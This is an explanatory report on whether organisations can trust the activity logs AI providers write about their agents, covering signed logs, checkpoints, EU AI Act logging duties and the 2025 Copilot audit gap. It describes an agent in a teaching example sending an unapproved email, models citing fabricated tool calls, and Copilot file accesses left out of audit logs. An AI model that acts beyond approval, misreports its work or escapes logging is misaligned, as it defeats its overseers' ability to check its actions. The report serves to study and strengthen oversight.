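# Can deployers trust the activity logs that AI providers produce about their own agents?

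## What an agent's activity log is and who writes it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software. It might search a database, edit files, send email or place an order. An activity log records the agent's messages, the operations it performed, their results and any approvals people gave. For many organisations, this log is the only detailed account of an agent's work, and they turn to it when something has gone wrong.

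An agent's *provider* is the company that builds it and, for hosted agents, also runs it. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the agent to work and is responsible for what it does, such as a law firm, hospital or bank. Often the provider writes the log and the deployer reads it. In that case, the deployer usually has to ask the provider whether the log is complete and unaltered, even though the provider's own product is being examined.

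### From a request to a log entry

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, invents a firm and its records for a teaching example that is small enough to follow from start to finish. No real agent ran. In the example, the firm's agent is allowed to summarise the documents in one folder and email them. On 6 March 2026 it sends a document to press@example.net.

A person types a request into a chat window. The program that receives it is the *harness*, the software around the model that calls tools on its behalf. The harness adds standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and passes all of it to the *model*. The model only turns text into more text, so it cannot send an email. What it returns is a *tool call*, a short structured message that names a tool, here `send_email`, and supplies the recipient and the attachment. The harness checks the call against whatever limits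 the firm has configured, perhaps shows the user a button to confirm, and hands the email to the mail system. The mail system returns a result, which the harness feeds back to the model so that the model can report to the user. Somewhere along the way the harness also adds an entry to the log. In simplified form, the entry for this email looks like this:

```
id           tx-23
time         2026-03-06 15:40:05 UTC
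user         alvarez
tool         send_email
recipient    press@example.net
attachment   41ab...07
confirmed    by alvarez, in the chat interface
```

The attachment line holds a fingerprint of the file, a value that changes if the file does.

Sending the email and the harness writing the log entry are separate operations, so either can happen without the other. A crash between the two steps is enough to cause a mismatch, and so is a setting that exempts one tool from logging.

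The developer of the harness also chooses what goes into each entry. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a common format to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, arguing that no standard existed for how agents should log. The proposal was one person's draft and lapsed in September 2026. It requires the record of a tool call to include the tool's name and a fingerprint of the arguments, but leaves out the arguments themselves to protect personal data. If an agent emailed the press, for example, the entry would show that it had called `send_email`, but a reader could confirm the recipient only if they already had the exact arguments and recomputed the fingerprint.

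The Model Context Protocol is the most common way of connecting agents to company systems. Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* reports that the protocol's latest release lets a company decide centrally which agents may reach which systems, but that the protocol has no built-in standard for tracing or logging what agents do there.

### Three arrangements

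A deployer can run the harness itself and call the provider's model over the internet. The deployer's machines then write the log, and its staff decide how long to keep it and who reads it. The provider may keep a separate record of the requests its model received. There would then be two records of the conversation with the model but only one of what the tools did, because the provider sees only what the harness sends it about the mail system. However, model companies also publish ready-made harnesses, and a deployer that installs one is running code in which the provider has already decided which events to log.

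With a hosted agent, the provider runs the model, the harness and usually the computer the tools run on. The deployer gets a dashboard or an export, but it can itself collect the traces that the agent leaves in systems the deployer owns. In Zhao's example, every external email has to pass through the firm's mail gateway, the server that relays outgoing messages, and the gateway keeps its own delivery log. An agent that books travel on a third party's website leaves the deployer much less, perhaps a card payment and a confirmation message.

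A deployer is least able to check the agent's log when the agent is a feature of office software that the provider also runs. The agent gets files from the provider's storage and sends mail through the provider's mail service, and the provider's audit system records both. A gateway log may still exist, but it comes from the same company as the agent's log. Different teams and code may produce the two logs, so comparing them can catch honest mistakes, but it protects much less against deliberate concealment by the provider.

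### Integrity, completeness, accuracy and availability

A log has *integrity* if nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them. It has *completeness* if every event of the kind it covers has an entry. It has *accuracy* if each entry correctly describes something that happened.

Financial auditors have long distinguished between whether recorded events took place and whether every event was recorded. Zhao reports that the international auditing standard ISA 315 calls the first property *occurrence* and the second *completeness*. To test occurrence, auditors start from an entry in the books and look for outside evidence, such as a delivery note. To test completeness, they start from the delivery note and look for the entry, so someone who has only the books cannot test completeness this way. Accuracy includes occurrence but also requires the details to be right, since an entry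 can record an email that was sent and still give the wrong recipient.

Zhao's firm runs into both problems. Its agent's log shows three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The log omits the fourth email even though it carries a valid *digital signature*, a value that shows who vouched for the data and that nobody has altered it since. The log does include the email to the press, and that entry matches the gateway's record. But the line "confirmed by alvarez" means only that the chat interface registered a confirmation under that person's account. The firm's rules required an approval from its authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, and that server's log contains none for this email. If the server's log is complete, the agent broke the rule, even though the agent's log appears to show a person agreeing.

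The entry also doesn't show what the person understood when confirming. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, makes a broader version of this complaint. Current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, but the paper argues that many serious failures come from confusion about who had delegated what to whom and who was supposed to be watching. A log could include everything it was designed to record and still contain nothing about that confusion.

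All of this assumes that the log is *available*, which depends on who keeps it, for how long, and who may read it. For another email in Zhao's case, the authorization server's log for the relevant hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. Zhao judges that email "undecidable" and counts the lost log as a separate failing. A deployer that runs its own harness can fix such problems itself. Under the other two arrangements, availability depends on the contract and on what the provider's product offers, and a deployer should check both before it needs the logs. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, observes that most mid-market companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

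### What people use the log for

An engineer who wants to know why the agent picked the wrong attachment needs a detailed log but can tolerate gaps. The provider and deployer both want the fault fixed, so neither has much reason to falsify the log, and a missing entry may delay the work by no more than an afternoon. Diagnosis is harder when the same fault breaks both the agent and its logging.

A provider that charges by use gains, at the deployer's expense, from log entries for work that never took place. For billing, the deployer is therefore concerned with whether the logged work happened, not with omitted entries, which save it money. It can compare the charges with its own count of the tasks it set.

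Suppose instead that the firm tells a regulator or a client that a person approved every external email in March. One unlogged email without an approval would make the statement false, so the log has to be complete for the whole month. The regulator or client also has no particular reason to trust the firm or its AI provider.

Deployers need the most from a log when they are in a dispute with the provider. Suppose an agent deletes client files, and the deployer blames the product while the provider blames an instruction from the deployer's staff. The deployer then needs the log to record the exact wording of that instruction, and needs to know that no entries are missing and none have been changed since the incident. It may need all this a year later, and from the provider, which is the other party to the dispute.

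### Why believe the provider, and why not

A deployer has good reasons to believe the provider most of the time. The provider of a hosted agent can record the request, the model's output, the calls that failed and the calls that the harness refused, while an outside record usually contains less detail. Zhao's gateway shows that the fourth email went out, but it would take a fuller record to tell whether the agent or a person using the same account sent it.

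The provider is also under contract, and forging records would expose it to claims for breach and quite possibly fraud. It sells the same product to many customers and would lose a lot of them if one caught it cheating. The gain from falsifying one customer's log is usually small, and the engineers who did it could reveal it.

These arguments are reasonable, but they mostly address deliberate forgery, and entries can be missing without it. A developer may never have written the code to record an event, or may have dropped a class of events to save storage. The provider then hands over an incomplete log in good faith. The commercial penalty works only if customers can catch the provider, and for that they need a second record. The contract has a similar weakness, because a deployer that sues has to prove what happened, and if the log is its only evidence, it is relying on the provider's own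 account of its product.

Zhao turns the difficulty into a small proof. Take the claim that every email the agent sent in March had a valid approval. Assume that the audited party, which for a hosted agent includes the provider, writes the log, and that it may leave actions out but never invents any. Call a method of checking *sound* if it answers "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. Now imagine two versions of March:

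- The agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with approval, and the log shows *a* and *b*.
- The agent sends *a*, *b* and *c*. Email *c* has no approval, and the log shows *a* and *b*.

The logs are identical, so a method that uses only the logs must return the same answer for both months. The only sound answer is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong for the month with *c* in it and "contradicted" would be wrong for the month without it.

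The proof does not depend on how likely the omission is. A deployer may reasonably judge that *c* is unlikely and carry on, but it has to estimate that probability from something other than the log, such as the provider's past conduct or spot checks against another record.

A single genuine log entry can disprove the claim that the agent sent no unapproved emails in March. If the entry shows an email sent that month, and a complete approvals record held by someone other than the provider contains no approval for it, the claim is false even if other log entries are missing. A provider's log is therefore far better evidence that the agent took a recorded action than that it took no others.

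### The EU AI Act and the logging standards

The EU AI Act imposes logging duties on providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and AI in products already covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Zhao notes that whether an agent qualifies depends on its use. An agent that sorts job applications probably qualifies, but one that emails documents for a law firm may well not.

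The European Commission's *Article 12* sets a design requirement that high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logging must capture events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so it has no such list for an agent that sends email. Logs of biometric identification must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

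Article 19, which the law firm activeMind.legal reprints, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers in paragraph 6. Each duty covers only the logs under that party's control. The provider of a hosted agent therefore bears most of the duty, and none of the three articles obliges it to give the deployer a copy. Six months is also short for a dispute, since contract claims can surface years after the event.

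A deployer that builds its own agent may also count as a provider under the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* reproduces the Act's definitions, under which a provider includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name. A bank that wraps its own harness around a purchased model could therefore have both sets of duties. In that case, the Act also requires a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply.

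None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists by article, do not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. But they let the European Commission limit Articles 12 and 19 for some Annex I products where sector law already gives equivalent protection.

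The regulation also strengthens the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. For the systems it supervises directly, the office can copy records during an inspection, order a company to retain data, and fine it for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This gives providers a further reason to keep accurate logs. However, only the regulator can use these powers, so a deployer with a grievance depends on it to act.

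Two technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks, and neither was final when Zhao checked in September 2026. The first, ISO/IEC 24970, is the international standard on AI system logging. National bodies voted on an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the text reached the final-draft stage in spring, and on 28 August it entered stage 50.20, part of the final approval phase. European adoption may take longer, since iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) listed a publication date of 14 June 2027. The second, prEN 18229-1, is a separate European standard. It went out for public comment in Britain in May, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and was listed as "under approval" on 29 September.

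Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) do not require an independent record, an account of the same events by a party that the log's author does not control. A provider could meet all its duties under these articles with a log that it alone writes and keeps. It is unclear whether either standard will add such a requirement. The public summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* mentions common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, but not a second writer. Zhao could not obtain the text of either standard. Zhao recommends that guidance ask each deployment to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely.

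## Signed logs: what a signature proves and what it leaves open

A provider that writes the only log can still offer to make later changes to it detectable. Most technical proposals for agent logs do this with digital signatures and a few related techniques that predate AI agents. These work well against alteration, but how well depends largely on who is altering the log. This is a problem for deployers because the provider usually holds the signing key.

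### A signed log of four emails

Suppose an agent sends four emails in a day and the harness logs them as entries e1 to e4. To seal the entries, the harness needs a hash function, a public calculation that turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits however long the input is. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

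Fingerprinting each entry separately would not be enough, because someone could delete an entry together with its fingerprint. The harness therefore builds a *hash chain*, in which each fingerprint also takes in the one before it. Writing H for the hash function and | for joining two pieces of data:

```
h1 = H(0  | e1)
h2 = H(h1 | e2)
h3 = H(h2 | e3)
h4 = H(h3 | e4)
```

The last value, h4, depends on every entry and on their order. The provider signs h4 with a secret key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check that the signature belongs to h4. To verify the log, the deployer recomputes h1 to h4 from the entries and checks the signature against the recomputed h4.

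If an intruder without the secret key changes the recipient in e2, then h2, h3 and h4 all change, and the signature no longer matches. Deleting e2 or swapping it with e3 has the same effect. The intruder can recompute all the fingerprints, since H is public, but cannot sign the new h4. Without a key, the chain would offer little protection against such an intruder. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, acknowledges that anyone with full control of the system's log can rewrite an unkeyed chain from any point and recompute the rest.

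However, if the fourth email was never logged, the log still verifies. The chain ends at h3, the provider signs h3, and the chain has no gap because its entries are linked only to one another and not to the mail system.

Someone can also remove entries from the end of a signed log without having the secret key. A log in use keeps growing, so the provider has to sign it at intervals, and there will often be a genuine older signature on h3. Removing e4 and attaching that older signature produces a shorter log that still verifies. *BioFirewall* explains that the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain itself, so a log with its end missing looks like one that was always shorter.

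Finally, the provider can rewrite e2, recompute h2 to h4 and sign the new h4. The altered log passes the deployer's checks because its hashes match and the provider's signature on h4 is valid.

Some systems use a keyed hash instead of a signature. This is faster, but the same secret key creates and checks the fingerprints, so anyone who can check an entry can also forge one. If a provider shared the key with its deployer, outsiders could not tell which of them had written an entry, and if the provider kept the key to itself, the deployer would have to rely on the provider to check the log.

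### What the tests tried

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) tested a keyed hash chain against five kinds of tampering, each on 100 logs of ten entries. These were changing a field in a middle entry, removing a middle entry, swapping the first two entries, replacing a keyed fingerprint with random characters, and forging the first entry while adjusting the second to match. The verifier caught all 500 attempts.

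The tamperer never had the key, so the result mainly confirms that the software implements the cryptography correctly. Fernandez did not cut entries off the end, rewrite the chain with the key, or keep an event from being logged. A keyed chain alone cannot reveal any of these actions, and they matter most to a deployer that doubts its provider.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a logging system and switched on its protections one at a time. They tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain hash chain caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed both changes to the final event because no later event stored a fingerprint of it. The chain caught none of ten *forks*, in which two versions of a log share a beginning and then diverge, because each version was valid on its own. The system detected the forks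 only after it had published fingerprints outside the machine. These rates overstate how well the plain chain detects tampering, since the tampering seems to have left the later fingerprints unchanged, and a more careful attacker would have recomputed them.

Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that an attacker takes over the machine at some point, and they aim to protect the entries written before then. But a provider controls its machine from the first entry, so a deployer that distrusts the provider has no earlier entries to rely on. The deployer can rely only on fingerprints that are already outside the provider's control.

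### Checkpoints and outside timestamps

A *checkpoint* is a fingerprint of the whole log at one moment, held by someone other than the log's writer. Suppose the provider sends the deployer h3 and the number of entries so far, which is three. If the provider later rewrites e2 and re-signs the chain, the deployer can recompute the fingerprint after three entries and see that it no longer matches h3. If the provider hands over a log with only two entries, the deployer can see from the count that it is too short. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on the safety of long-running agents, proves that a checkpoint recording the log's length exposes any log shorter than that.

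Entries written since the last checkpoint have no such protection. If the next checkpoint is due at six, the provider can rewrite or delete the afternoon's entries until then. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action in high-risk deployments and one per mission in a low-risk simulator.

Frequent checkpoints are cheap. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that it would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events to publish a fingerprint after every 100 events on a low-cost blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. At one event a second, that leaves about 100 seconds of the log exposed. Publishing after every ten events would cost about $23 per 100,000 events and leave about ten seconds exposed. The researchers consider a public blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed on anyone neutral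 to hold the fingerprints. A deployer and its provider can name a holder in their existing contract. The deployer can also keep the checkpoints itself, provided the provider signs each one so that it cannot later accuse the deployer of making them up.

Somebody has to keep the checkpoints, and some systems leave this to the user. *BioFirewall* supplies a connection for an outside store but does not run one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, returns its latest fingerprint on request so that operators can save it elsewhere. A product can therefore have a "tamper-evident" log with no checkpoints. A deployer should ask who holds the checkpoints and how often they arrive. It should also watch for late ones, because an operator may delay publication on purpose, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out.

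A timestamp authority receives a fingerprint of the data, adds the time and signs both, which shows that the data existed by then. This prevents backdating, because a provider that writes a new log in June cannot get a March timestamp for it. But the provider could have obtained timestamps for two different versions in March and chosen between them later. If it holds the only copies, it can also discard entries along with their timestamps.

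A lost entry can't be recovered from its fingerprint. If the provider loses the whole log, a checkpoint shows that a log existed but not what was in it.

### Merkle trees and witnesses

To compare a log with a checkpoint in this way, the deployer needs every entry up to that point. That is awkward if there are a million of them, or if some belong to the provider's other customers. A *Merkle tree* arranges the fingerprints so that a short proof will do. For the four emails it looks like this:

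```
              root = H(p | q)
             /               \
      p = H(a | b)        q = H(c | d)
       /      \            /      \
  a = H(e1) b = H(e2)  c = H(e3) d = H(e4)
```

The root is the fingerprint of the whole log, so the checkpoint consists of the root and the number of entries. To show that e3 is in the log, the provider sends the deployer e3, d and p. The deployer computes c from e3, q from c and d, and the root from p and q, then compares the result with the root on its checkpoint. This *inclusion proof* uses two fingerprints and reveals no other email. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 (2^20 is 1,048,576).

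A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. Suppose the deployer saved the root, p, when the log had two entries. Once the log has four entries, the provider sends the new root and q, and the deployer checks that H(p | q) equals the new root. If the provider had altered e1 or e2 in the meantime, it would need to find some other q that made the old p fit the new root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. For a million entries, this proof also takes about 20 fingerprints.

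Neither proof catches anything that a checkpoint and a full copy of the log would miss, but the tree makes it possible to check the log with little work and without exposing other people's data. An inclusion proof cannot show that no further email went out. But if the deployer finds a delivery in its own mail gateway, it can demand the inclusion proof for the matching entry, and a provider that cannot produce one has to explain why.

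A provider could still keep one log for the deployer and another for a regulator, each with its own signatures, checkpoints and consistency proofs, and both readers' checks would pass. An outside party called a *witness* can prevent this. It checks each new root against the last one it saw and countersigns it if the two are consistent. If both readers accept only roots with that witness's signature, the provider cannot maintain two versions without the witness's help. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for web certificates, uses the same kind of tree.

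*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) also avoids relying on a single outside log service. Where one service might be compromised, the paper proposes registering records with several and checking that they agree. But all of the services receive only what the provider submits, so if the provider leaves out an email, none of them will have a record of it.

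### Attested hardware

Attestation lets the deployer check which software signed an entry, which brings the evidence closer to the moment the harness creates it. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, take a fingerprint of its code and sign that fingerprint with the chip's own key. The deployer compares it with the fingerprint of a published version of the logging software. If they match, the published version signed the entries, and the provider has not secretly replaced it with a version that skips certain events. This assumes that the chip's key is safe and that someone competent has read the published code.

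The attested program can log only what reaches it. If the agent also has the password to a second mail account, any email it sends from that account bypasses the program, and the attestation remains valid.

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their current system, but as future work they propose attesting the gateway through which the agent calls its tools. If that gateway held the only credentials the mail system accepts, the agent could not send email without going through it. Attestation would then help somewhat with completeness, though the result would also depend heavily on the mail system rejecting all other credentials. The researchers still count a stolen attestation key and channels outside the attested area as risks.

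Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, draws a similar boundary in software. The program that runs the tools issues a receipt for each call, sealed with a key that the model does not have, so the model cannot forge a receipt for a call that never took place. On a benchmark of simulated responses, comparing the model's statements with the receipts caught 94.2% of references to fabricated calls. The receipts are useful protection against the model's errors, but they protect less against the provider, which controls the program that issues them when the agent is hosted. Basu describes the receipts as complete because the program issues exactly one per call, and the deployer of a hosted agent would have to trust the provider that this is true.

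### A deployed example: Amazon's CloudTrail

CloudTrail logs activity in customers' Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes an optional check on those logs. When a customer turns it on, CloudTrail takes a fingerprint of every log file it delivers to the customer's storage. Every hour it also delivers a *digest file*, which lists the past hour's log files and their fingerprints. AWS signs each digest with a secret key, and each digest contains the signature of the one before, so the digests form a chain.

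AWS says the check shows whether a log file changed "after CloudTrail delivered it". The check does not cover the earlier steps, in which CloudTrail detects an event, records it and writes it to a file.

The hours in the digests also refer to when log files were delivered, not when events happened. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that a late digest can contain events from before its stated start time, and that CloudTrail issues "backfill" digests for log files that processing delays kept out of the original. CloudTrail sends a digest even for an hour without activity. The customer can use this to show that no log files arrived in that hour, but not to prove that nothing happened during it.

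Signed logs can have gaps. If a customer switches validation off for a week, CloudTrail creates no digests for the log files delivered that week, and the next chain of digests has no link to the old one. AWS's checking tool detects changed or deleted log files and digests, but according to AWS, the tool validates only log files listed in a digest.

Signed digests work well against an intruder, or a dishonest employee of the customer, who gets into the storage and tries to remove the traces, because neither has AWS's key. They offer less protection against AWS itself, which records the events, writes the digests and holds the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues object that the design trusts AWS as the operator, so it fails when AWS is a party to the dispute.

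That is correct for recording but, I would argue on AWS's behalf, too harsh on what happens afterwards.

Once a customer has copied the digests to storage outside AWS, they serve as hourly checkpoints signed by AWS, so AWS could not later present a different version of the logs for those hours. If an agent provider sent its deployers signed digests in the same way, that would remove most of the worry about later alteration, but it would not help with events that were never logged.

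### Why no seal shows that a log is complete

Zhao's proof about the two versions of March, in which the provider's log is the same whether or not an unapproved email went out, also applies to sealed logs. In both versions, the provider chains the entries for emails *a* and *b*, signs the result and sends a checkpoint to an outside holder. Because the entries are identical, the seals can be identical too, so a reader can't use them to tell the two versions apart. Adding more such devices doesn't help, because they protect only the entries the provider chose to submit. On this argument, a provider's log can help contradict a claim of full compliance but can never support one by itself.

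Zhao's model assumes that the provider never invents actions. It also assumes that independent writers, such as the mail gateway, are outside the provider's control and accurately record what passes through them, and that an approval recorded under a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

The assumption that the provider never invents actions is doubtful. A provider that charges by use has a motive to invent work, and Zhao cites an experiment in which the hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications. Without this assumption, more histories could explain the same records, so the log is even less able to support a claim about what the agent did. The log also becomes less able to contradict such a claim, because an entry that shows a violation might be false. A provider has little reason to invent evidence against its own product, though it might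 well invent an instruction from the deployer's staff.

The mail gateway is not independent if the provider also runs it, as may happen when the agent is built into office software. Shared passwords and stolen sessions undermine the assumption about approvals.

The proof also holds verdicts to a stricter standard than auditors normally use, because Zhao deliberately leaves out sampling and tolerance for small errors. A deployer that accepts a high probability rather than certainty could use spot checks. Suppose it picks 300 deliveries at random from its own gateway and looks for each one in the agent's log. If sloppy logging omits 1% of emails, the chance that all 300 have entries is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so the deployer will very probably notice. If the log conceals a single email out of 10,000, the same sample will find it only 3% of the time.

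Support requires something that rules out an unrecorded violation. The proof allows this to be prevention instead of a second record. If the gateway refuses every email without a valid approval, and the agent has no other way to send one, there are no unapproved emails to leave out of the log. Zhao recommends such a check for the firm in the example.

### The month of emails

The policy in Zhao's example covers external emails with attachments. Before the agent sends one, a signed-in person must approve it through the authorization server, and the approval must specify the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. One approval may cover several documents for the same recipient. The claim to check is that every such email sent in March met this policy.

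The agent's configuration shows only that it could email any address, so on that evidence the claim is undecidable. The records of the four emails give more to work with:

| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server | Mail gateway | Verdict on this email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names an approval | Approval by alvarez at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and file | Delivery at 10:02:15, file matches | Meets the policy |
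| tx-23 | Confirmation in the chat interface only | No approval | Delivery, file matches | Violates the policy |
| tx-31 | Names no approval | Log for that hour missing | Delivery | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No entry | No approval | Delivery from the agent's account | Undecidable |

The claim about March is *contradicted* by tx-23 alone. Without tx-23, it would be *undecidable*, not *supported*, because support requires a complete gateway log and a matching approval for every delivery in it. Only tx-19 gets a clean result, which depends on three records, each from a different writer.

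Even the contradiction holds only if the server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have approved tx-23. Because the policy allows approval in advance, that period includes time before the email went out. If the firm had lost an hour of the log from that time, the missing approval might have been in it, and tx-23 would be undecidable as well. Zhao stipulates that the log is complete for this purpose, but a real auditor would have to establish that.

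A gateway that recorded which program sent each message could establish who sent the fourth email. Zhao has not tested the method but outlines a test, which involves planting known violations, deleting some of the evidence, re-signing a shortened log and counting the wrong verdicts.

Approvals raise the same problem as emails. If only the provider records them, the records can look the same whether or not a person agreed. Fernandez proposes that the person sign each decision with a key that the agent's system does not hold. In tests on 200 signed approvals, the verifier rejected all 1,800 attempts to alter, forge or reuse one. But the agent's system still assembles the evidence that the person signs, so a valid approval may rest on a misleading account of what the agent was about to do.

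### The case for signed agent logs

Proponents of signed agent logs can accept nearly all of this and still have a good case. Several, including Sharif, have submitted drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force, but these are individual proposals with no official standing.

Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, argues that operators can change the logs they control and that no third party vouches for those logs. In this draft, the operator signs a record of every consequential action and registers it with an independent custodian that has no financial interest in the agent's behaviour. According to Emirdag, this evidence shows what the operator recorded and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the action was correct or lawful.

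Signed logs are very useful in a dispute. Suppose an agent deletes client files on Monday and the custodian receives the signed entries the same day. By the time lawyers get involved on Friday, neither side can change those entries. If the provider's log attributes the deletion to an instruction from the deployer's staff, the provider has committed to the wording of that instruction before learning what other records contain. Much of the motive to falsify a log arises only after something has gone wrong, when it is too late to alter the signed entries. A provider that wants to hide an event has to leave it out at the time, often before it knows that the event will matter.

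A signature also holds the provider to the log it produced. If the provider signed a log of three emails and the gateway shows four, it cannot substitute a fuller log and deny having signed the first. But the signature commits the provider only to the entries in the log, and does not assert that the log is complete. A deployer that wants the provider to be accountable for omissions can have it sign a statement that the log lists every external email the agent sent in March. Some pollution laws similarly attach liability to the signature on a company's own reports.

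The drafts are less convincing on completeness. Emirdag numbers the records in sequence to make omissions detectable. A gap in the sequence can reveal that a record has disappeared, but an action the software never captured leaves no gap. The operator in this draft is also the organisation that deploys the agent. If the agent is hosted, the deployer could end up signing records that the provider's software captured, and so vouching for data it cannot check.

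Sharif's format likewise forbids gaps and requires an entry documenting any crash, which again relies on the writer. The format also has to let firms erase personal data, so it replaces an erased entry with a "tombstone" that stores the original fingerprint, and checking software then accepts the break in the chain. Whoever controls the log can use a tombstone to remove an inconvenient entry, although readers will see that something was deleted. *aiAuthZ* handles erasure better because it builds its chain from fingerprints of the content, so a firm can destroy the content and leave the chain intact.

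In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) aim to provide assurance that a recorded conversation is the one that took place. A signature alone cannot do that, so they also look to attestation and outside log services.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz come closest to Zhao's position. They accept that an agent's record of itself is not enough to give a third party evidence that the agent's side cannot disown. In their design, the user's system, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, linked by shared identifiers, and the service records the request it received rather than the agent's description of it. They admit that this fails if the service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude. Otherwise, the service's record can reveal an action missing from the agent's signed log.

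## Microsoft 365 Copilot: file accesses missing from customers' audit logs

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. It answers questions and drafts documents using the files, emails and chats the signed-in user has permission to open. Microsoft runs the assistant, stores the files and writes the audit log, so of the three arrangements between provider and deployer, this one leaves the customer least able to check the log. In 2025 a researcher found that the log had been leaving out some of the files Copilot opened.

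The audit log is part of Purview, Microsoft's suite of compliance tools. It records actions across a customer's account, such as sign-ins and file downloads, and each exchange with Copilot gets a CopilotInteraction entry. According to Microsoft's documentation from February 2026, each entry contains the user, the time, the application, and references to "all resources" that Copilot accessed for the request. For each file, the entry gives the name, location and sensitivity label, and shows whether Copilot read, created or changed it. Customers with auditing switched on get these entries without further setup. A company might use them after an employee leaves for a competitor, to see which documents that person collected through Copilot.

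### How the gap came to light

Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, came across the problem on 4 July 2025. Pistachio was developing a feature that depended on the audit log, and the log did not reliably reflect his test requests. He describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* how Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that it had opened one. He then found that a user could cause this deliberately, for any file.

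Korman immediately reported the fault to the Microsoft Security Response Center. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although the center still listed the report as one it was trying to reproduce. On 2 August Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. He published his post on 19 August.

*AI assistant*, an article on the German technology news site heise, reports that the security researcher Michael Bargury pointed out the same logging errors at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Microsoft could therefore have known about the errors much earlier, and the gap was open for at least a year. The software left information out of the logs, but nobody has shown that anyone altered an entry, so heise's headline goes too far in saying that Copilot "falsified" them.

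The number of accesses that went unrecorded is unknown. Korman found the fault by chance and concludes that any organisation using Copilot probably has an incorrect log. That is plausible for a company with thousands of users, but one chance discovery is weak evidence of how often the fault occurred. There is also little public evidence. *Incident 1218* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists Korman's post as its only report. However, Microsoft fixed the fault and rated its severity, which confirms that it was real.

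### An entry without the file's name

Accounts differ on what was missing. Korman writes that the log was "empty" in these cases, which could mean that Copilot's exchange with the user left no entry at all. heise describes an empty entry. Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft's office software for administrators, reports in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* that the system captured an audit event without the name of the file. Redmond tested only after the fix, when the file details appeared correctly, so he did not observe the fault himself. But his account is consistent with heise's, and both are probably right.

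On that reading, the difference would have looked roughly like this, with invented details:

```
                  normal entry          entry with the fault
type              CopilotInteraction    CopilotInteraction
user              alvarez               alvarez
time              10:02                 10:02
files accessed    salaries.xlsx         (none)
```

The entry on the right is much more useful to an investigator than no entry, because it shows that alvarez used Copilot at 10:02 and gives a reason to look for the conversation itself. But an investigator who starts from the file and searches the log for everyone who opened `salaries.xlsx` would not find alvarez. The log may have included every conversation with Copilot but not every file access.

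The customer could not have spotted the missing file accesses by reading the log. Copilot can answer some questions without opening a file, so an entry that lists no files looks normal. The number of entries would also have been correct. A hash chain and a signature would not have helped, because Microsoft's software would have hashed and signed the entry with the field already blank.

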